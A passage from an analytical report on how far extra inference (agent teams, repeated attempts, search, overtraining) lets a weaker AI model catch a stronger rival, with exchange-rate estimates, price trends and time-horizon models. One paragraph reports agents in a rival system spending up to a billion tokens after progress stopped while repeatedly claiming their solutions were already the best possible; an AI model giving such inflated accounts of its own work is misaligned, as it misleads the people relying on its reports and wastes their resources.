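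Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, had more success with central direction on research and software tasks with budgets of up to a billion tokens. In their system, a coordinating agent gets a fresh summary of all the experiments so far and assigns a different experiment to each worker. Workers run several trials before the next round. The coordinator used less than 0.6% of the tokens, and removing its assignments slowed progress.

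Rival systems wasted much more effort. In one, two agents built the same feature even though one had posted a note claiming it. In another run of that system, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents continued until they had used a billion, mostly repeating that their solutions were already the best possible. On one programming task, Zhang and colleagues' system matched the strongest rival's final result using the same underlying model and about a fourteenth of the tokens. That comparison used three runs per system, while most of their others used only one. Better organisation can therefore help as much as a large advantage in compute, but whoever is ahead can adopt it too.

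Even this system was only 6.6 to 7.3 times as fast with fifteen workers as with one. If the whole shortfall came from work that must be done sequentially, that work would be 8% to 9% of the total, and by Amdahl's law the speedup could never exceed about 11 to 13 times. The most efficient team size also varies with the work. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

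### A weaker model's team against one stronger agent

Wang and colleagues also compared their small model, Qwen, with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger one. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. On a budget large enough for five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams got a better top score than GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. They did so on six of the eight when Qwen was priced by the token instead of by the chips it occupied.

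On the formal proofs, for example, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 out of 100, against 47.9 for five GPT-5.6-sol agents at the same cost. GPT-5.6-sol's scores varied little from run to run on many tasks, so extra attempts didn't help much.

This is good evidence that a weaker model can catch up on work with automatic scoring, but only the weaker model worked in a team in this comparison. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol also gains from teams. They asked for the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. A team of four agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes, while the best program from four agents working separately was 3,160 bytes. A stronger model that also worked in teams could regain much of its advantage.

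On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 74.9% alone and 78.4% as a swarm, according to Morph's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a page from a software vendor. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, came out less than three months later and scored 83.2% alone and 86.3% as a swarm, according to the online reference site AgentWiki. One instance of the newer model therefore beat a swarm of the older one, and using a swarm raised the newer model's score by almost as much (3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the older model).

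The gap can be much larger when the weaker model mostly lacks the necessary ability. On ARC-AGI-3, teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents did several times better than separate agents but still failed 92% of the time. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily.

If a follower with limited access to a better model uses it only as the coordinator, the quality of the workers still seems to matter. In tests on web research, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong sub-agents and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak sub-agents and a strong coordinator. Zhang and colleagues found that cheaper workers could beat stronger ones at equal cost on some tasks but not on others.

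### How many instances can a stock of chips run?

The chips running a model need enough memory for its weights, which all the instances on a machine share, and for each instance's own context. They also have to produce tokens fast enough for every instance.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a machine with four of Nvidia's H200 chips ran 10 to 12 agents using the 27-billion-weight model, so 100 agents needed up to 40 chips. At that rate, 100,000 H200s could run 250,000 to 300,000 agents at once. The same chips could run far fewer agents using a much larger model. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would not fit on four H200s, which have about 564 gigabytes of memory in total.

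Estimates for leading developers are higher. Ord notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. The number depends on what each copy is doing, because an agent on a long task needs more memory than a chatbot answering short questions.

Checking the work can need hardware too. Wang and colleagues used a team of 100 agents to write faster programs for AI chips. They needed 40 H200s to run the model and another 100 chips to test the programs, so counting only the chips that ran the model would have left out most of the chips used.

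Using more inference on each task also means that the same chips can complete fewer tasks. If a stock of chips supplies C units of inference a day and each task uses c units, the chips can complete C/c tasks a day. Raising c a hundredfold cuts that number to a hundredth, whether the extra inference goes into longer runs, repeated attempts or larger teams. Ord points out that one can also think of this as the same number of AI workers, each working a hundred times more slowly.

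For example, suppose that 100,000 H200s run 250,000 agents, and each run takes 12 hours. The chips can then complete 500,000 runs a day:

| Agents per task | Tasks per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 10, as one team | 50,000 |
| 100, as ten teams of ten | 5,000 |

Now suppose that a leader has a tenth as many chips as the follower and its model needs the same number of chips per agent. Using one agent per task, the leader completes 50,000 tasks a day. If a team of ten follower agents matches one leader agent, the follower can match the leader on all 50,000 tasks. If the follower needs ten teams of ten for each task, it can match the quality of the leader's work on only 5,000. If the leader's model is larger and needs three times as many chips per agent, the leader completes only about 17,000 tasks a day, and the follower can match about 30% of them using 100 agents per task.

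## How much inference replaces how much training

More attempts, longer runs and larger teams can help a follower make up for a weaker model. To judge how large a gap it can overcome this way, the follower needs to know how much extra inference makes up for, say, ten times less training. Researchers have measured this tradeoff in board games and with language models.

### A formula for equal budgets

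Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, worked out how much extra inference a small model can use before it costs as much as a larger one. Their formula rests on two standard approximations. A model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. In training, each token takes about 6N operations, because the program also has to work out how to adjust every weight. If a developer trains the model on D_pretrain tokens and it later generates D_inference tokens, the total computation is

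6N × D_pretrain + 2N × D_inference

A model with M times as many weights costs M times this total, if it trains on the same text and generates the same number of tokens. Now suppose the small model multiplies its inference by k. The two models cost the same when

6N × D_pretrain + k × 2N × D_inference = M × (6N × D_pretrain + 2N × D_inference)

and solving for k gives

k = M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)

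The first term, M, reflects the small model's cheaper tokens. The second is the saving on training, spread over everything the model later generates.

If M is 14 and the developer uses ten times as many tokens in pre-training as in all later use, the small model can multiply its inference by 14 + 3 × 10 × 13, or 404. If later use is instead ten times as large as pre-training, the multiplier is only about 18, because the compute saved on training is spread over a hundred times as many tokens. The formula gives how much inference the small model can use without exceeding the larger model's total compute. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough to match the larger model's performance.

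### Snell and colleagues' experiments

Snell and colleagues compared a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, with a model that had about 14 times as many weights. They used 500 high-school competition problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

The small model used its extra inference in one of two ways. In the first, a version trained to correct its own answers produced a series of revisions. In the second, a search program built solutions step by step, using a reward model to score each step and continuing from the most promising ones. The larger model gave one answer to each problem.

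The comparison covered three levels of use, for which the formula gives multipliers of about 258, 63 and 16. With 258 times its usual inference, the revising model beat the larger one on easy, medium and hard problems, and its accuracy on easy problems was 21.6% higher in relative terms. With a multiplier of 16, it was still ahead on easy problems but behind on the others, and its accuracy on hard ones was 37.2% lower. Search did worse than revision, with accuracy 52.9% lower than the larger model's on hard problems at the same multiplier. No search method made much progress on the most difficult fifth of the problems.

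The conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (2025), also counts the reward model's compute. This doubles the inference compute and changes the 3 in the formula to 3/2, so the two multipliers in the example become 209 and 16. The experimental results are the same but now correspond to about half as much use of the model.

Two other groups have reproduced the main findings with open models, but the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. PaLM 2 needed special training to revise its answers, and even then it changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones at the next revision. Modern reasoning models learn during ordinary post-training to check their work.

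The comparison also favoured the small model, because the larger model had only one try and its extra training budget went only into more weights. A developer with 14 times the training budget would normally use more text as well, which should produce a better model for the same money.

### When both rivals have already paid for training

The formula suits a developer who has not yet trained anything and is deciding how to divide a budget. The leader and the follower have already trained their models and can't recover the compute they spent, so the saving on training drops out of the formula and leaves k = M. With equal inference compute, a follower whose model is 14 times smaller can generate 14 tokens for each one the leader generates.

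This is close to the multiplier of 16 at which Snell and colleagues' small model lost on medium and hard problems. The follower would need about 18 times the leader's inference compute to reach the multiplier of 258, at which the small model won at all three difficulty levels. Even that assumes the leader answers each question only once.

Two models can also differ much less in inference compute per token than in training compute, because many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. In the pair of OpenAI models that Ruiloba Portilla compared, the larger one took nine times as much computation to train but uses 5.1 billion weights per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one. With the same inference compute, a follower using the smaller model would get only about 1.4 tokens for each of the leader's.

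Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, compared models at equal inference compute, which is the right test once training is over. They used the 7-billion-weight and 34-billion-weight versions of Llemma, a mathematics model. When both models made repeated attempts, the smaller one did better until it had made about 128 attempts per problem. After that, its accuracy levelled off and the larger model did better. This is a problem for a follower with a weaker model but more compute, because it hoped to have the advantage at large compute budgets.

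Wu and colleagues improved the smaller model's results with a search method that uses a reward model to score partial solutions, gives the promising ones more of the budget for the next step, and ends with a weighted vote. With this method, the 7-billion-weight model reached about the same accuracy as the larger one with half the computation. It also beat the larger model at every budget when the larger model used ordinary majority voting. But a leader could adopt the same search method.

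### Exchange rates in board games

The trade-off between training and inference is easy to measure in games, because researchers can vary training and search separately and the results are unambiguous. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many players of Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. As in AlphaGo Zero, a trained network guided each player's search. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play. At that rate, a player with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search to play equally well.

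Training and inference can substitute for each other because this kind of training teaches the network to predict what a search would find. A search with a better network therefore needs to examine fewer positions.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The odds are the same in a simple lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In such a lottery, a player with ten times its opponent's compute would still lose one game in eleven.

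Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the rate at which search replaces training changes with the standard of play. Among weak players, replacing 10 times the training took about 40 times as much search, while among strong players, replacing 40 times the training took about 13 times as much. The tradeoff disappeared close to perfect play, because a bigger network could not reach that standard without enough search.

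A match between a weak chess engine with plenty of time and a strong one with little could provide an even more direct test. The available figures come from enthusiasts and mostly show how much an engine gains from more time. According to a post in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, doubling the engine Komodo's time from half a second to one second per move added 107 rating points. Going from two seconds to four added 81, enough to score about 61% against an opponent that still takes two seconds. If every doubling added 81 points, an engine rated 200 points lower would need about five and a half times as long per move to catch up. The true figure is probably higher, since the gains shrink as thinking time grows. *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9*, on the chess programming site rebel13.nl, describes the same shrinking gains for another engine.

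### Exchange rates for language models

Epoch AI's survey also covers language models. It examined several techniques, including repeated attempts, chains of thought and changes in model size, and estimated how far added inference could replace training:

| Kind of task | Extra inference per answer | Training it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
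| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row applies only to programming problems and formal proofs. Epoch AI has low confidence in it because the estimate extends a trend over twice the range of the data. AlphaCode's results show that the amount of training inference can replace depends heavily on the check. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, about 28 times as much inference replaced ten times the training. Beyond that point, further attempts stopped helping.

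The limit on how much training inference can replace matters as much as the rate of exchange. A single technique typically makes up for about a tenfold difference in training compute. Combining techniques can extend this to a hundredfold or perhaps a thousandfold, but techniques that work in similar ways add little to one another. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute can therefore often catch up with a manageable amount of extra inference, but one with a ten-thousandth probably can't, except on tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably.

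The survey dates from before reasoning models, but newer data are broadly consistent with it. In Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA comparison, described earlier, making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute took about 14 times as many tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the token counts imply 14.) The difference in computation is probably smaller, since models with less training tend to have fewer weights and use less compute per token. On a test of reasoning about long documents, the difference was about tenfold. These comparisons are rough, because training figures are mostly estimates and the models differ in more than training compute.

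In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord summarizes the earlier evidence as showing that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. By that estimate, matching the effect of ten times as much pre-training takes 10 to 100 times as much inference.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and ten times its inference compute. If the follower needs 15 times as much inference compute per task to match the leader's standard, it can do about two-thirds as many tasks as the leader. If it needs 100 times as much, it can do a tenth as many.

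### Training a model for repeated attempts

A follower that has not yet trained its model can plan for heavy use of inference. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per weight. The rule comes from a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Training a smaller model on more text, which developers call overtraining, can produce one that is just as good and takes less compute to run. Epoch AI estimates that overtraining can cut inference compute by a factor of 5, but that this requires about 16 times as much training.

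This is worthwhile if people use the model enough. According to Graphcore Research's *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a summary of one analysis, developers should train substantially smaller models for longer if they expect around a billion requests or more. Developers already do this. Meta trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on about 290 tokens per weight, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on nearly 900.

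That analysis assumed one answer per request. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* extends it to repeated attempts. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts, so the best design balances the quality of each attempt against the number of attempts. The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 small models, with 5 million to 901 million weights, and found that the best model was far smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggests and trained on far more text.

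In one comparison with equal training and inference budgets, a model with 37 million weights scored 49.9% on a word-prediction test, while the best model that followed the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per weight scored 27.3% with 455 million weights. The smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per weight, and the inference budget allowed it 27 attempts per question instead of 2. Smaller models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, and on all three tasks used to test the models after further training.

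These scores measure coverage, so they assume a reliable way to check answers. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were simple enough for them. There may also be a limit to how far developers can shrink a model. Ruiloba Portilla cites research suggesting that below a certain size a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much text it is trained on, because common tasks use up its capacity.

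Overtraining also helps the leader. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends. Smaller models make the leader's tokens cheaper, so a follower with a small model loses some of its cost advantage.

A better-trained model also makes every copy more productive. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a developer can double its output by either running twice as many copies or doubling its training compute, and both options take the same total compute. Doing both would quadruple its output for twice the total compute. This works only within a limited range, where a leader that can do both gets more from each increase than a follower that can only add copies.

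### The rate depends on how the follower uses its compute

Any exchange rate between inference and training depends on how the extra inference is used, and a poor method can waste most of it. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion weights and generated more than 30 billion tokens. On competition mathematics and GPQA, they compared majority voting with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. They also tried using only the attempts that finished first, on the theory that long reasoning is often a sign of trouble.

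No strategy was best for every model. The table shows the share of 30 competition problems that three of the models solved.

| Model | Beam search | Majority voting | Shortest attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |

For Qwen3-235B, voting solved two and a half times as many problems as beam search with about the same number of tokens. Using only the shortest attempts halved that model's token use without lowering its accuracy, but doing the same with Qwen3-32B drastically lowered accuracy. The test had only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two means little, but these differences in accuracy are much larger.

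Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to post-training. Some models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, while others are more accurate when they are brief. Wider beam searches generally made results worse or left them unchanged. The researchers recommend voting over many attempts for every type of model when compute is plentiful, although voting has the ceiling described earlier.

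The best strategy can also vary by problem. Snell and colleagues found that easy problems gained most from successive revisions, while hard ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the strategy by difficulty matched the performance of ordinary best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation needed to estimate difficulty. A follower could gain as much from this method as from four times as many chips, until the leader adopted it too.

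### Better data, algorithms and reinforcement learning

Most of these measurements compare models built in much the same way but with different amounts of training compute. A real leader may also have better data, better algorithms or more effective reinforcement learning, and the exchange rates don't cover those advantages.

Ruiloba Portilla reports that on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, training a model to reason improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. A follower that matched the leader's training compute but lacked this method would be in roughly the same position as one with a tenth of the compute. The compute needed to catch up might be quite different, though, because Zhou's results showed that part of a lead from reinforcement learning disappears when both models make many attempts.

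Better data can be much harder to replace with extra inference. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. Epoch AI's ordinary exchange rate excludes tasks that depend on specific facts. If the leader has trained its model on thousands of unpublished laboratory results, the follower's model cannot work them out by thinking for longer. It would have to find the information with tools or repeat the experiments.

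Better algorithms can raise a model's quality, reduce the computation needed for each token, or both. If the leader finds a way to run its model with a third of the computation, the follower needs three times its previous advantage in chips to keep the same ratio of its tokens to the leader's, even though neither model has become more capable. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly, so an exchange rate measured in dollars goes out of date sooner than one measured in computation.

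## What it costs to make up a lag of months

People usually describe a lead in AI as a length of time, such as six months, rather than as a ratio of training compute. A follower that wants to make up a six-month lag with inference has to convert that lag into a ratio of compute. It can estimate the ratio from falling prices, from the growth of time horizons, or from how often models fail on long tasks.

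### Falling prices

Suppose the leader's newest model reaches a certain score for $1 per task, and the cheapest model that could reach it a year ago cost $13 per task. A follower still using the old model would spend 13 times as much as the leader for the same result.

Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell on average by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores at different dates on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In some cases the price fell much faster. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of GPQA science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents per question.

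*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. More importantly for a follower, it estimated how much of the decline came from better algorithms.

The price of using a model depends on the seller's profit margin and the price of hardware, as well as on how much computation the model needs. When chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins, the follower's old model gets cheaper too, so these savings don't help the leader pull ahead. If both rivals run their own models on the same kind of chips, the difference between them is how much computation each model needs. To isolate that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which sell at close to cost because any hosting company can offer them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3-fold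 a year. They call this algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data and designs that use only some of a model's weights for each token.

If the cost of a given score falls r-fold a year, making up a lag of m months takes r^(m/12) times as much inference:

| Lag | Using the full price decline (13-fold a year) | Using algorithmic progress alone (3-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
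| 3 months | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 13 times | 3 times |

The last column is the better guide for rivals with the same chips, but it may be too high, because some of the progress lies in the software that runs models, which a follower can use with its old model. For a follower close behind the leader, it may instead be too low, because prices fall fastest for new levels of performance. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium before others catch up. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gundlach and colleagues saw faster declines at higher levels among open models too.

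The table applies only to levels of performance that the older model can reach. A score enters the price data only when some model first achieves it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that could both score 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. But the article also notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that their predecessors could not do with any amount of inference.

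The leader's published scores can also make the gap look wider than it is, because the leader often spends more to get them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held that cost fixed, scores on GPQA improved only about half as fast. Holding it fixed made much less difference for software repair and competition mathematics. Part of a leader's advantage on a test like GPQA may therefore come from extra inference, which a follower with plenty of compute can match.

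### What a larger token budget is worth in months

Time horizons provide a second estimate. In the AISI hacking tests described earlier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, using 20 times the tokens lengthened the horizon as much as 13 months of progress would.

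This figure makes the follower's position look better than it is, because it compares a follower using 50 million tokens with a leader using 2.5 million. If the leader also uses 50 million, the follower needs another sevenfold gain from budgets larger than those in this comparison, where its model may have stopped improving. The sevenfold gain was also measured on the best models. The weaker model in AISI's comparison gained slightly less, about sixfold, which is worth about 12 months on the same trend.

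The trend itself matters more. AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and two models released after that, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, for models released over the past year, AISI estimates a doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget. The next table shows how the conversion changes, assuming the horizon grows steadily as tokens multiply.

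| Doubling time of the horizon | What 20 times the tokens is worth | Tokens to make up 3 months | Tokens to make up 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 22 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 4.7 months | 13 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 67 to 91 days | 6 to 8 months | 3 to 4 times | 8 to 18 times |

The faster the leading models improve, the more tokens a follower needs to make up for each month of lag. A follower planning for a six-month lag from the trend of late 2025 would have expected to need about twice the leader's tokens. At the recent pace, it would need at least eight times as many.

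Extra tokens can make up a longer lag when progress is slower. METR (2026) reports that time horizons on its original set of tasks, which are mostly software work, doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. If extra tokens helped as much there as in AISI's tests, a 20-fold increase would make up a lag of about 20 months. But METR's estimates for individual models are imprecise. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of more than 8 months of progress on that trend. A follower using a test like this could easily misjudge a lag of a few months.

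A study by the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research seems to show that even less extra compute can make up for a lag. In the study, AI models' hacking horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, The Decoder reports. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget grew from 2 million tokens to 10 million. At that rate of doubling, five times the tokens would make up for a lag of 10 months. However, the researchers re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model got a second attempt at those tasks as well as a larger budget, and its earlier successes still counted, so some of the gain probably came from trying again.

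### How a small lag grows on long tasks

A third method starts from the way success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. One way this could happen is if a long task is a chain of many small steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole. An agent's 50% time horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive element. If the horizon is h, the agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability

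2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares a model's success rate, and so does halving the model's horizon. If the leader succeeds at a task with probability p, a follower with half the leader's horizon succeeds with probability p². For example, if the leader's horizon is 10 hours and the follower's is 5, the leader succeeds on 50% of ten-hour tasks and the follower on 25%. On tasks of about 33 hours, their success rates are 10% and 1%.

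To match one attempt by the leader, the follower needs enough attempts, n, that 1 − (1 − p²)^n is at least p. With a quarter of the leader's horizon, its success rate is p⁴ instead. These are the numbers of attempts it needs if they are independent and a perfect verifier picks out any success:

| Leader's success rate | Attempts with half the leader's horizon | Attempts with a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
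| 90% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 11 |
| 10% | 11 | 1,054 |
| 1% | 101 | about 1 million |

The follower therefore needs few extra attempts to make up the same lag on tasks that the leader usually completes, but very many on tasks at the edge of the leader's ability. The leader also gains from repeated attempts. If it makes ten attempts at a task where it succeeds 10% of the time, the follower with half the horizon needs about 105 attempts to match it.

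The verifier also has to be extremely accurate. In the last row, the follower with half the horizon succeeds in one attempt in 10,000, so a verifier that passes only 0.1% of wrong answers would let through about ten of them for every correct one.

A follower can avoid much of this extra computation if it can check its work partway through. Suppose it divides a task in the last row into ten equal stages and has a reliable test for each. With half the leader's horizon, it passes any one stage about 40% of the time, so it needs an average of 2.5 tries per stage. The whole task then takes about as much computation as 2.5 full runs, compared with an average of 10,000 full runs to get one success without the tests. The leader would need about 1.6 full runs with the same tests, so the follower uses about 1.6 times as much computation as the leader instead of about 100 times. Few real tasks divide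 this neatly, but a good set of intermediate tests may help a follower more than a very large stock of chips.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The constant-rate model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because three stages with an 80% chance of success each give about a 50% chance overall. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons, which suggests that success falls more gradually with length than the model implies.

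In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since accepted another researcher's finding that a declining failure rate fits METR's data better than a constant one. The revised model raises the exponent t/h to a power of about 0.6, so a follower with half the horizon succeeds with probability p^1.52 instead of p².

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, offers a different explanation that fits the data about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, rather than as a series of chances to fail. In the simplest version, the odds of success are the model's horizon divided by the task's length (h/t), so a follower with half the horizon has half the odds on the same task.

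The choice of model hardly matters on tasks that the leader completes half the time, but it matters enormously on harder ones. This table shows how many attempts a follower with half the horizon needs:

| Leader's success rate | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate | Length as a difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | 101 | 11 | 2 |

METR's data can't show which column is right, because the curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon, where most of the evidence is, and separate only at the extremes. Results from other tests conflict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell with the number of steps much as a constant failure rate predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), success often fell faster than that. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks, so a constant failure rate predicted 33% on tasks about four times as long,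 but the model completed only 22%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that an exponential curve and METR's logistic one gave much the same rankings of models and roughly similar horizons on a set of mathematical programming puzzles.

We also can't infer from these curves how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve that flattens out on long tasks is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises as an agent works. For instance, each task might have its own constant failure rate, low for some and high for others. The successes on long tasks would then come mostly from tasks with low rates, and the average would look as if agents became more reliable over time.

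Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Qwen3-8B did chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 72% when the chain had 48. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, its error rate was again about the same as on the short task. Dividing a task into checked stages may therefore help a weak model even more than the constant-rate model implies.

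The most important assumption for a follower relying on repeated attempts is that the attempts are independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model ran one of METR's tasks several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the variation is therefore between tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. In the extreme case, a leader with a 10% success rate solves the same 10% of tasks every time, and a follower with a 1% success rate stays at 1% however many attempts it makes.

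### Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

These calculations can be done with current prices for Ergo, a model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026 and whose weights anyone can download. On a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo completed 65.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3% (Amazon, 2026). Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, which Amazon's cloud division says is a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

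If Ergo's failures were independent, the cheaper model would easily be the better choice. Two attempts would both fail on 0.346 × 0.346 = 12% of tasks, so at least one would succeed on 88%, for $2.82 instead of about $14.

But 65.4% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose that Ergo always completes half of the tasks, has a 50% chance per attempt on each of another 31%, and never completes the remaining 19%. Its average is still about 65%, but two attempts would raise it only to 73%, and no number of attempts would raise it above 81%. These proportions are invented, but the small GPT-5.4 nano model behaved similarly in the software-repair experiment described earlier. Eight attempts raised its success rate from 67% to 79%, where it levelled off. If each attempt had an independent 67% chance of success on every task, eight attempts would have raised the rate above 99.9%.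 If Ergo's failures are similar to nano's, it will never match one attempt by Opus 5.5 on these tasks, even though ten attempts by Ergo cost no more than that one attempt.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. The Rundown AI advises buyers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. Suppose a programmer reviews each attempt and asks for another until one is good enough. Even if every retry has the same chance of success, Opus 5.5 is cheaper per accepted result once a review costs more than about $40, or 24 minutes at $100 an hour. If Ergo keeps failing on the same tasks, Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper at a lower review cost.

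Ergo's price is a tenth of Opus 5.5's, but it may use more than a tenth of the computation. The price of Opus 5.5 includes Anthropic's profit, and Amazon runs Ergo on hardware that it designs itself. A government or company choosing which model to run on its own chips might therefore get fewer than ten attempts by a model like Ergo for each attempt by a model like Opus 5.5.

The gap also depends on the type of work. On DeepSWE, a public software benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%, so there was no lag to make up. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Ergo completed 20.5% and Opus 5.5 completed 60.1%. Even if its failures were independent, Ergo would need about four attempts per task to match Opus 5.5 and about six to match Claude Fable 5.2, which completed 72.6%.

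## Time limits: when added inference comes too late

A follower that can afford all the inference it needs may still get its answer too late, especially if it relies on long runs.

### Why long runs are slow

Because a model writes its tokens one at a time, a million tokens take 2.8 hours at 100 tokens a second. Reading is much faster because a model can process all of its input together. Tools also add delays that a faster model doesn't shorten, such as a ten-minute wait for a test suite. For this reason, *Timely Machine* (2026) argues that an agent's inference should be tied to clock time instead of steps of computation.

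The best models can be very slow because they write so much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks this model, at its highest reasoning effort, first of 74 for intelligence but 72nd of 73 for performance, which covers speed. The model writes 103 tokens a second, but its answer begins after 232 seconds, long enough to write about 24,000 tokens. Each task in the site's test suite takes it about 44 minutes.

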